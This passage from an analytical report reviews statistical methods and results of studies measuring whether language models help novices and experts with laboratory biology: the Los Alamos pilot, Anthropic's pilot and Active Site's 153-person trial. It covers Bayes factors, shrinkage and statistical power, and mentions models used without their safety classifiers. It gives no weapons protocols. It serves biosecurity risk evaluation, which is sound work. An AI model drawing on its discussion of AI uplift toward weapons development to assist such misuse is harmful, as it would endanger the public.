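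The factor of 8 depends on the assumed standard error. It falls to about 4 with the largest standard error that fits the footnote and rises above 100 with the smallest. It also slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis, because the assumed gain of one point is close to the observed gain. If the prior instead covers many possible gains and treats small ones as the most likely (a half-normal distribution with a scale of one point), the factor is about 5. Whether the factor is 5 or 8, the result is moderate evidence *for* uplift among experts using a model without refusals.

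For the students, the same standard error gives a factor of about 0.25 for a one-point gain, which is evidence against a gain that large. For a half-point gain the factor is 1, because the observed 0.25 is halfway between zero and 0.5. But these students were using a model that sometimes refused to help, so the result is only weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do for students without its safeguards.

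### Shrinking the outcomes toward each other

The problem that the Bonferroni correction addresses also affects Bayesian analyses. When a study measures many outcomes, the largest gain is probably partly due to luck, and a Bayesian who took it at face value would overestimate the uplift. Bayesians usually address this by analysing all the outcomes together in a hierarchical model. The model treats the true gains on different tasks as related and moves each estimate toward the common mean, which is called shrinkage.

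Suppose that the experts' gains on the five tasks were those in the table below. They are invented, but they average 0.88 like the real ones. Each has a standard error of 0.7, and to keep the arithmetic simple their errors are independent. Suppose also that the true gains differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate then keeps this share of its distance from the mean:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.7²) = 0.25 / 0.74 ≈ 0.34

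| Task | Observed gain | One-sided p-value | Gain after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.005 | 1.22 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.046 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The gains on tasks A and B are statistically significant without a correction for multiple testing, but no task's gain is significant after correcting for 50 tests. The hierarchical model lowers the estimate for task A by about a third, which addresses the concern that luck inflated it. It raises the estimate for task E because the results on the other four tasks suggest that GPT-4 helps. An analyst who looked at task E alone, and considered every effect size equally plausible beforehand, would put the probability of any real gain on that task at 56%. Using all five tasks raises that probability to about 90%.

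If task A had the same gain of 1.9 but the other four tasks had losses, so that the five averaged zero, shrinkage would reduce the 1.9 to 0.64, because the gain would look much more like a fluke. The Bonferroni correction would apply the same threshold to task A regardless of the results on the other tasks.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the true gains vary, which analysts usually estimate from the data. The invented gains differ by about as much as they would by chance alone, so an analysis that estimated this variation would pull them even closer to 0.88. In OpenAI's real data, the same people did every task, so the errors would be partly shared and the common mean would be less certain than this example implies. Shrinkage makes sense only if the outcomes are related. Pooling accuracy across the five tasks would be reasonable, as Active Site's researchers later pooled their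 laboratory tasks, but pooling accuracy with the time taken would make much less sense.

### Which mistake costs more

A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. In the worked example, the correction raises the chance of missing a real one-point gain from 24% to 80%. Researchers accept a trade like this when the main danger is publishing a false discovery, because a later study can still find an effect they missed. A missed hazard, however, may cause harm before another study is done.

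The right threshold depends on how much worse it would be to miss real uplift than to add unnecessary safeguards. Suppose a developer gives a one-point gain a 5% prior and thinks releasing a model with unnoticed uplift would be ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the developer should add safeguards once the Bayes factor exceeds 19/10, or 1.9. With the standard error of 0.42, a result exactly at the uncorrected threshold has a Bayes factor of about 3, and one exactly at the corrected threshold has a factor of about 90. A developer who waited for significance after the correction would therefore require nearly fifty times as much evidence as these assumptions justify (own calculation). OpenAI later took a precautionary position in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it rejected waiting for a biological threat event before deciding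 how much protection is sufficient.

False alarms do harm, though, because people soon learn to ignore them. If a developer ran 50 uncorrected tests on every new model and treated any significant result as a warning, it would get a warning for about nine in ten models that gave no uplift. Choosing one primary endpoint beforehand, or shrinking the estimates for related outcomes, avoids most of these false alarms without making a real effect so hard to detect.

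Researchers still use the Bonferroni correction. Gupta and colleagues applied it in addition to their 10% minimum gain, and a difference had to pass both tests twice, once for plans people wrote from scratch with the model and once for existing plans they revised with it. Each added condition reduces the chance of a false alarm but raises the chance of missing a real hazard. On OpenAI's scale, 10% of the range is 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short of the minimum, even though no one could use the data to distinguish a true gain of 0.88 from one of 0.9.

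## Laboratory pilots with eight to ten people

Participants in RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial only had to write. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a task and struggle to put into words. A novice might be unable to carry out even excellent instructions from a chatbot. The earliest attempts to test this in a laboratory were pilots with ten people or fewer. We can learn almost nothing from them about the size of any uplift, but they did show where people fail and how well they do without AI.

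### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. The study randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five the internet plus ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

The task was to get bacteria to make proinsulin, the protein that the body turns into insulin, which is a harmless exercise that biologists do routinely. Participants altered the bacteria on the first day, grew them and switched on production of the protein on the second, and prepared a sample on the third. The researchers mostly judged each day's work by whether the bacteria had grown. At the end, they checked the samples for proinsulin with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their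 mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed in the sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The risk ratio in the first row is about 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 20 (own calculation). Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly call their results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift or with ChatGPT making people perform worse. In the other two rows, the groups differ by one person.

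Eight of the nine failures across both attempts happened on day two. All seven people who reached day three passed it, but two of their samples, one from each group, contained no detectable proinsulin, which judging success by growth alone would have missed.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. A lone attacker wouldn't have this help, so the control group's three successes in five probably overstate what novices can do with the internet alone. Help with prompts may have improved the ChatGPT group's results too. Comparing only the first attempts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

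In preparatory work, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly fell back on the written instructions. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

### What five people a group can reveal

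Fisher's exact test, also used in the invented trial of forty novices, is easy to do by hand with only ten participants. Four of the ten succeeded on the first attempt, three of them with ChatGPT.

There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten for the ChatGPT group. Of these, 60 include exactly three of the four people who succeeded (4 ways to choose those three, times 15 ways to choose the other two from the six who failed), and 6 include all four. By chance alone, then, three or more of the successes would fall in the ChatGPT group in 66 of 252 cases, which gives a p-value of 0.26. The p-value for each of the other two rows in the table is 0.50.

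A significant result at the 5% level needs a gap of at least four successes. Four against none gives 6/252, or 0.024, and so does five against one. A gap of three is never enough: four against one, for example, gives 0.10. The chance of a gap of four or more depends on the true success rates (own calculation):

| True rate without AI | True rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
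| 0% | 60% | 34% |
| 20% | 60% | 14% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |
| 60% | 100% | 9% |

The second line uses the rates that the Los Alamos groups showed on their first attempt. If those were the true rates, about six out of seven such pilots would give a null result. The last line assumes an easy task. Even an AI system that guaranteed success would almost never produce a significant difference there, because the control group would do too well.

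A null result from such a pilot is weak evidence against uplift. It is 86% likely if the rates are 20% and 60%. If both are 20%, it is 99.8% likely, because with so few people the test gives a false alarm far less often than the nominal 5%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 0.86, which moves a 50% prior on uplift to about 46%. (Using 5% in the formula for a bare verdict would give 0.90.) A significant result would have been strong evidence, with a factor of about 60, but the pilot had little chance of producing one.

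The counts themselves, however, weakly favour uplift. Here "uplift" means that the AI group has the higher success rate, with all such pairs of rates equally plausible, and "no uplift" means that both groups have the same rate, with all values equally plausible. Under these assumptions, the first-attempt results favour uplift by about 2.3 to 1, which would raise a 50% prior to about 69%. For each of the other two outcomes, the factor is about 1.1 (own calculations). All of these factors are weak evidence by Jeffreys's convention. Someone who reads only "not significant" would lower their estimate slightly, but the whole table justifies leaving it unchanged or raising it a little.

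### Anthropic's pilot and the UK's internal studies

The AI developer Anthropic ran an even smaller laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), some participants had a version of Claude and the others had only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. It gave no scores or group sizes, and it described the tasks as fairly basic.

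If the groups had four people each and the tasks were pass or fail, a result would have been significant only if all four Claude users passed and nobody in the control group did. A single success in the control group would have made significance impossible. Given how well the control group performed, the null result was probably close to inevitable, so it is not a reason to lower an estimate of uplift. Anthropic said that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

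The control group's good performance is more informative. If all four people in a control group succeeded, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate would be above 55% with 95% probability (own calculation). Anthropic took its result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many had suggested. That seems reasonable for these basic tasks, but people can manage simple procedures and still fail at hard ones. If novices can already do a step without AI, then AI adds little misuse risk at that step, but the step was also protecting us less than we thought.

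The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* made a more worrying claim in December 2025. It said that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute didn't publish the number of participants, so these studies may not have been small. It also didn't say how often people without a model succeeded at the same tasks, so the uplift can't be calculated.

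The link between AI use and success is also weak evidence, since persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. UK AISI reported one comparison with an internet-only group, in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. But that result covers only writing a protocol, so it doesn't show whether novices can follow one. The laboratory results can't support a calculated update in either direction until the institute publishes them, which it says it hopes to do.

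### Description or power

Romero-Severson and colleagues knew their pilot was too small for a significant result, and they argue that future uplift studies shouldn't aim for one. In their view, people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is so hard to measure, that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies. They would rather researchers record each stage of the work in detail, including the mistakes people made and how they used the AI system.

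Their reasons are partly practical. They think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and that knowing how AI helps can suggest safeguards. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse instructions for operating particular laboratory equipment. Laboratory studies are also too slow to repeat for every new model, so they propose using a few large ones to find where uplift occurs and turning those moments into automated tests.

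Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power. Detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 60% with that power would take about 35 people per group (own calculation).

Description is enough to support some claims but not others. One volunteer looking for a red button that doesn't exist shows, without a control group, that the model can misdescribe equipment. But "ChatGPT helps people get through day two" is a comparison, and more detailed notes on the same ten people would add little support for it. On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users who tried day two passed it, compared with one of four in the control group. That could easily happen if the more careful workers were in the ChatGPT group. Random assignment reliably evens out such differences only in larger groups, so the variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them.

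The claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer also looks doubtful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds to develop weapons. That was a yes-or-no decision, and it depended on how much the model might help. Anthropic didn't wait for a significant result, so Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a decision like this needs an estimate of uplift and its uncertainty more than a significance test, but getting a narrow interval around that estimate takes just as many participants as a powerful test.

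Their rule of thumb for sample size has the same problem. They suggest that the AI group should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs 100 people. They justify this by wanting to catch successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but it isn't clear why the two probabilities should be equal. Even if they were, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one such case, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people (own calculation). A single success also wouldn't prove that the AI system had caused it.

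A small study can still be worth publishing if its authors are open about its limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends that evaluators state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when the sample is small. The Los Alamos researchers and Anthropic were both candid about these limits.

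### Planning the next trial

Large laboratory trials are expensive, so it makes sense to find the problems in a small one first. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, Active Site's trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR also recommends starting pilots now for studies of expert teams, for which researchers do not yet have good measures of success.

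A trial that builds on the Los Alamos pilot could record day two in more detail, since that is where people failed, and should test for the finished product as well as for growth. It could also divide the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. In their pilot, only four of the ten participants reached day three on the first attempt, so there was little to observe there.

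They also concluded that their task was too easy. They call a task "resolving" if few or none of the people without AI can complete it, which leaves room for AI to help. Finding such a task would take many trial runs, so they suggest making an ordinary one harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. This could work, but an artificial obstacle may have little to do with what stops real attackers, and a task that everyone in both groups fails can't show uplift either.

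Researchers planning the next trial most need to know the control success rate, because the sample size depends on it. If they want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with a one-sided test at the 5% level, they need just over 20 participants a group when 40% of people succeed without AI, about 75 when 20% do, and about 380 when 5% do. On the first attempt at Los Alamos, one of the five people in the control group succeeded. That result gives a 95% credible interval for the true rate of about 4% to 64%, which covers all three cases. Giving all ten people the internet alone would have helped only a little, because two successes in ten would still leave a range of 6% to 52% (own calculations, with every rate equally plausible beforehand).

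A pilot of this size can therefore show that a task is neither trivial nor hopeless, but it can't determine how large the next trial should be. Active Site's researchers ran pilot tests before their trial, but the tasks proved much harder than those tests and their expert advisers had suggested. Hong and colleagues concluded that a realistic estimate of the control group's success rate may require larger pilots.

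## Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory uplift study with fifteen times as many people as the Los Alamos pilot. Participants with AI models completed the core tasks slightly less often than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, though. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the main comparison is weak evidence about how much AI helps.

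### Design

Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five harmless tasks:

- measuring small amounts of liquid accurately (pipetting)
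- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture)
- joining pieces of DNA (cloning)
- producing a harmless virus (virus production)
- measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains (RNA quantification)

The three core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was completing all three. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them any techniques. They had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

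Both groups could use the internet. The AI group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Refusals are therefore less likely to explain a weak effect here than in RAND's exercise. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, so the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models rather than any single model. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before Active Site assigned them to groups. Four control participants later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

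Participants knew which group they were in, but the scorers did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups before passing them on. The researchers registered the trial before it began. They later replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes, and lowered the standard for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they are unlikely to have made them to favour a result.

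### Results

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary endpoint) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
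| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The interval for the primary endpoint includes both a fourfold reduction in success and a more than 2.5-fold increase. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The trial provides much firmer evidence about how often novices with AI succeed than about uplift. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% (own calculation). Active Site had planned for a 40% success rate, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 27%. Both figures were clearly too high for these tasks in eight weeks, whatever the true uplift was.

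Cell culture shows the clearest benefit from AI. The figures in the table count everyone Active Site randomised, including 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (the per-protocol group), 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a risk ratio of 1.28 (interval 1.02 to 1.63, p = 0.025). The result is significant in this group and narrowly misses significance in the full group, but the estimated uplift is nearly the same, so the two analyses support nearly the same conclusion. The full group is the safer basis for an estimate, because access to AI could affect who keeps attending.

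Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.0125, and the cell culture result would not have met that threshold in either analysis.

AI users also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to eleven days. This evidence partly overlaps with the difference in success rates, because the average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial. A higher success rate therefore lowers the average by itself.

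### Progress through the steps

Someone who never starts a task gets the same pass-or-fail score as someone who fails at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For every step except completing cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached it.

That count is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. The researchers therefore fitted an ordinal regression, which uses only the furthest step each person reached on a task and estimates the odds ratio for getting further. The posterior probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The model assumes that AI has the same effect on the odds at every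 step. This fits cloning poorly, because the AI group led at the earlier steps but fell behind at the end.

Each task also had a milestone, an intermediate goal that the researchers had registered in advance. In cell culture, 75% of the AI group reached it, compared with 65% of the control group. The figures were 29% and 24% in cloning, 13% in both groups in virus production, and 18% and 9% in RNA quantification. None of the differences was statistically significant.

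Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, and it would matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks. But the trial ended too early to test this, and in cloning, the group that was ahead at the earlier steps did not finish more often.

### How the trial lost its power

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers assumed that 53% of the control group would complete cell culture, 58.5% cloning and 42% virus production. They expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, so they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the two. That puts the share of the control group completing all three tasks at 18.8%, compared with 13% (0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42) if the tasks were independent. They assumed the corresponding share of the AI group would be 40.4%. At those rates, about 75 people per group would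 give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result.

The actual control rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. The assumption for cell culture was almost exactly right, although the paper calls success at this task much higher than anticipated. The assumptions for cloning and virus production were more than three times the actual rates. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference, a risk ratio of about 2.6 (own calculation).

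Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the observed control rate and got about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Neither effect size came from the observed difference, so these figures are not "observed power". The original plan assumed an odds ratio of about 2.9, so 73% is the closest equivalent of the planned 90%.

Even these figures look too high for Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than its nominal 5% level when successes are rare. Adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that would have been significant gives about 24% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3. At this control rate, 90% power for an odds ratio of 2 would take roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. (All the figures in this paragraph are own calculations.)

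### The pooled model

The five tasks gave 765 pass-or-fail results, which contain far more information than nine completed sequences. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all of them. It is a logistic regression, which means that it adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds of success:

log odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task

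The last term applies only to people in the AI group. The analysis then works as follows.

1. Each task has its own level of difficulty, so that a success in RNA quantification is more impressive than one in pipetting.
2. Each participant has a level of skill that carries over between tasks. Without this term, the model would treat one person's five results as if they came from five people.
3. AI may help more with some tasks than with others, but the model assumes that its effects on different tasks are related. It estimates how much they vary and shrinks them accordingly, as in the worked example for OpenAI's trial.
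4. Starting from weak priors, a computer draws 4,000 sets of values that are plausible given the data. For each set, the researchers predict success rates with and without AI and divide one by the other. They do this for the core sequence, and also for a new task and new participants of the same kind.

The skill term has a large effect here. If success on each of the three core tasks had been independent, only about 1.2% of the control group would have completed all three (own calculation), but 6.6% did. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others, partly because only those who had completed cell culture could attempt virus production.

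For a typical task of this kind, the model's average risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The ratio is above 1 in 85.5% of the posterior draws, but that includes gains too small to matter. If the draws roughly follow a lognormal distribution, there is about a 13% probability that AI at least doubles success on a typical task (own calculation).

For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It is above 1 even though fewer AI users completed the sequence, because the model uses the results of all five tasks, and under it the one-person deficit is largely due to chance. In its public summary, Active Site gives this interval right after the primary result, as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice. Readers could easily mistake it for the planned test's interval, which is much wider.

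### How much weight the pooled estimate deserves

Hong and colleagues planned the primary test in advance, but they turned to pooling only after the primary endpoint had produced too few successes. By then they could have included or left out pipetting, used the steps instead of the final outcomes, or chosen a different statistical model, and readers can't know what they would have chosen if the results had been different.

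The researchers chose between four models by a fixed method, cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. The two models with a skill term did far better than the two without one. The chosen model, which pools AI's effects across tasks, scored −309.0, and the next-best model, which doesn't, scored −310.8. That difference hardly favours either model, so the case for pooling rests mainly on the judgement that the tasks are similar.

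The design also lets some of the benefit count twice. Only people who had completed cell culture could attempt virus production, so any help with cell culture gave more of the AI group a chance at the later task. Among those who had completed cell culture, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the control group went on to produce the virus, which lowers the ratio from 1.54 to 1.23 (own calculation). However, the people who got that far may differ between the groups, which could bias this comparison. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate AI's effect on one task from the order and timing of the tasks.

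Still, the pooled estimate is more useful than the primary result alone. The researchers labelled it as post hoc and published their code, and all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. They also included cloning, where the AI group did worse, rather than only the task that looked best for AI. Without the model, uplift would have to be estimated from nine people. A modest benefit of around 1.4 on a typical task is a reasonable best guess for mid-2025 models, but the uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the interval indicates. The paper's claim to have excluded average effects above 2.6 also depends on the model's assumptions being correct.

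### Why AI helped so little

Tests of the models on their own had suggested a larger effect. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The gap has several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues report that the models often suggested the wrong materials for cloning. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

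Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went further by checking the AI group's notebooks. Sixty of its members requested materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people requested several options and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of the 29 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to apply the trial's null result to newer models.

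Lack of tacit skill explains less than many people expected. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it without AI or a teacher. It was also the task where AI helped most clearly. In cloning, where people first had to solve a problem on paper, AI showed no benefit. Tacit skill must still have mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach to cloning failed anyway. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI gave a large benefit on tasks done entirely at a computer. This fits the idea that physical work limits what AI can add, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

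Participants may also not have used the models well. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem, but 40% of the AI group had no recorded image uploads. The share who never uploaded an image may be lower, because the researchers couldn't count images uploaded to Claude. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to complete cell culture. People who used the models more had somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation of use, interval 0.71 to 2.73). That interval is too wide to support Hong and colleagues' view that the result is evidence against a simple link between use and success, and it is compatible with the link that UK AISI reported.

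Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that novices learn laboratory technique better by watching than by reading. However, AI users could divide their votes among several models, so the ranking doesn't show that they found video more helpful than AI as a whole. AI users' belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them. These are all opinions, but the AI users based theirs on experience with the models.

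### Lessons from running the trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. This trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and four new frontier models came out in that time. He proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside faster automated tests for each release, to check whether those tests still predict how much the models help people. His plan works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model after releasing it, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

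He also values the trial for establishing how novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial if it finds that AI adds, say, 15 percentage points. A repeat with the same number of participants and the same control rate would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large (own calculation), but detecting a doubling of the control rate would take a much larger trial.

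Righetti is less sure how well such trials predict what happens outside them. Their results depend on both what a model can do and how well participants use it. A trial could underestimate the real effect if people take months to learn to use a new model well, or if others later build tools that make it more useful. He therefore wants developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since developing them takes months.

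## Bayes factors computed from the Active Site result

Nine people completed the core sequence in Active Site's trial, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. The p-value of 0.759 doesn't tell a reader how much less likely a doubling or a tripling of the success rate has become, but the counts do. They are weak evidence against a doubling, moderate evidence against a tripling and strong evidence against a fivefold gain. (All Bayes factors, posteriors and fitted rates in this section are own calculations from the published figures.)

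The Bayes factors for the earlier trials were the probability of the result if there is uplift divided by its probability if there is none. This section uses the inverse, which is easier here, so a factor above 1 counts against uplift. Dividing the prior odds of uplift by the factor gives the posterior odds.

### Four of 77 against five of 76

If AI makes no difference, both groups have the same success rate, and the best estimate of it is 9/153, or 5.88%. If AI doubles the success rate, the control rate that makes the observed counts most probable is 3.88% (the smaller solution of 306p² − 244p + 9 = 0), which puts the AI group at 7.75%. At those rates, the expected counts are about three completions without AI and six with it, compared with the five without AI and four with it that the trial observed.

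Each success contributes its rate to the probability of the data, and each failure contributes one minus its rate. Dividing the probabilities under no uplift by those under a doubling gives

control group: (0.0588/0.0388)^5 × (0.9412/0.9612)^71 ≈ 1.80

AI group: (0.0588/0.0775)^4 × (0.9412/0.9225)^73 ≈ 1.43

both groups: 1.80 × 1.43 ≈ 2.6

So the result is about 2.6 times as probable with no uplift as with a doubling. A reader who gave the doubling a 50% chance has prior odds of 1, posterior odds of 1/2.6, and a posterior probability of 28%. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

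| Risk ratio tested | Best-fitting rates, without and with AI | Factor favouring no uplift | Posterior from a 20% prior | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.9%, 6.8% | 1.4 | 15% | 42% | 74% |
| 2 | 3.9%, 7.8% | 2.6 | 9% | 28% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.9%, 8.6% | 7.2 | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.9%, 9.5% | 39 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

Each row compares one size of uplift with none, so the posteriors in a column don't add up to anything.

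By Jeffreys's convention, the first two factors are weak evidence. Someone who was fairly confident that AI doubles novices' success can reasonably still think so. Vaccaro and colleagues used a fivefold gain as their example of a worrying uplift, and even a reader who gave that gain an 80% probability before the trial should now put it below 10%. The trial lacked the power to settle whether AI gives a modest benefit, but its nine completions are enough to make a very large benefit unlikely for these novices, tasks and models.

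The counts also lower the probability more than the null result alone, which at 36% power takes a 50% prior only to 40%. The counts take it to 28% because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group, and most null results would be more favorable to AI than that.

When success is rare, one can avoid using the control rate by taking the nine completions as given and considering only which group each came from. A completion has about a 50% chance of coming from the AI group if there is no uplift, and about a 67% chance if AI doubles the success rate. Four of the nine came from the AI group, so the Bayes factor for no uplift over a doubling is (0.503/0.670)^4 × (0.497/0.330)^5, or about 2.5, close to the result of the full calculation.

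The shortcut also shows that the trial was unlikely to give strong evidence for no uplift, even if AI truly made no difference. In that case, the most likely splits of nine completions are four with AI and five without, which favours no uplift over a doubling by a factor of 2.5, and five with AI and four without, which favours it by only 1.2. For a typical result to favour no uplift by 10 to 1, the trial would have needed about 39 completions, or roughly 660 participants at this success rate.

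### The control rate is also an estimate

A tempting way to simplify the calculation is to treat the control rate as known. Five of 76 people succeeded without AI, so the analyst sets the control rate at 6.6% and asks only whether the AI group's result fits 6.6% or 13.2% better. The factor becomes

(1/2)^4 × (0.934/0.868)^73 ≈ 13

This is five times the correct figure, and it would lower a 50% prior on a doubling to 7% instead of 28%. The error comes from treating the control group's observed success rate as its true rate. Five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and if the true rate was near 4%, the four successes among AI users are compatible with a doubling. Doubling the observed rate instead gives 13.2%, at which ten AI users should have finished, so four looks like strong evidence against a doubling.

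Other control rates inside that interval give very different Bayes factors. Fixing the rate at 2.8% gives a factor of about 0.5, which favours the doubling, while fixing it at 14.5% gives nearly 50,000. Holding the rate fixed was legitimate in the invented trial of forty novices because everyone had agreed on a control rate of 20% beforehand, but nobody knew the rate for Active Site's tasks in advance.

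Fitting the control rate separately under each hypothesis avoids this error but only approximates a true Bayes factor, which averages the likelihood over all possible control rates, weighted by their prior plausibility. Fitting uses only the best rate. One reasonable prior treats a rate between 2% and 4% as just as plausible as one between 4% and 8%, and so on up the scale, and averaging over it gives 2.6 again. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the factor rises to about 3.9, because this prior gives more weight to the higher control rates that a doubling fits badly. The factors in the table are therefore accurate to within about a factor of two for modest uplifts, and more decimal places would be misleading.

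### The planned scenario and the difficulty of the task

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed counts are about 15 trillion times less probable under those rates than under a common rate of 5.9%. A reader might conclude that the trial refuted the uplift its designers expected, a risk ratio of 2.15.

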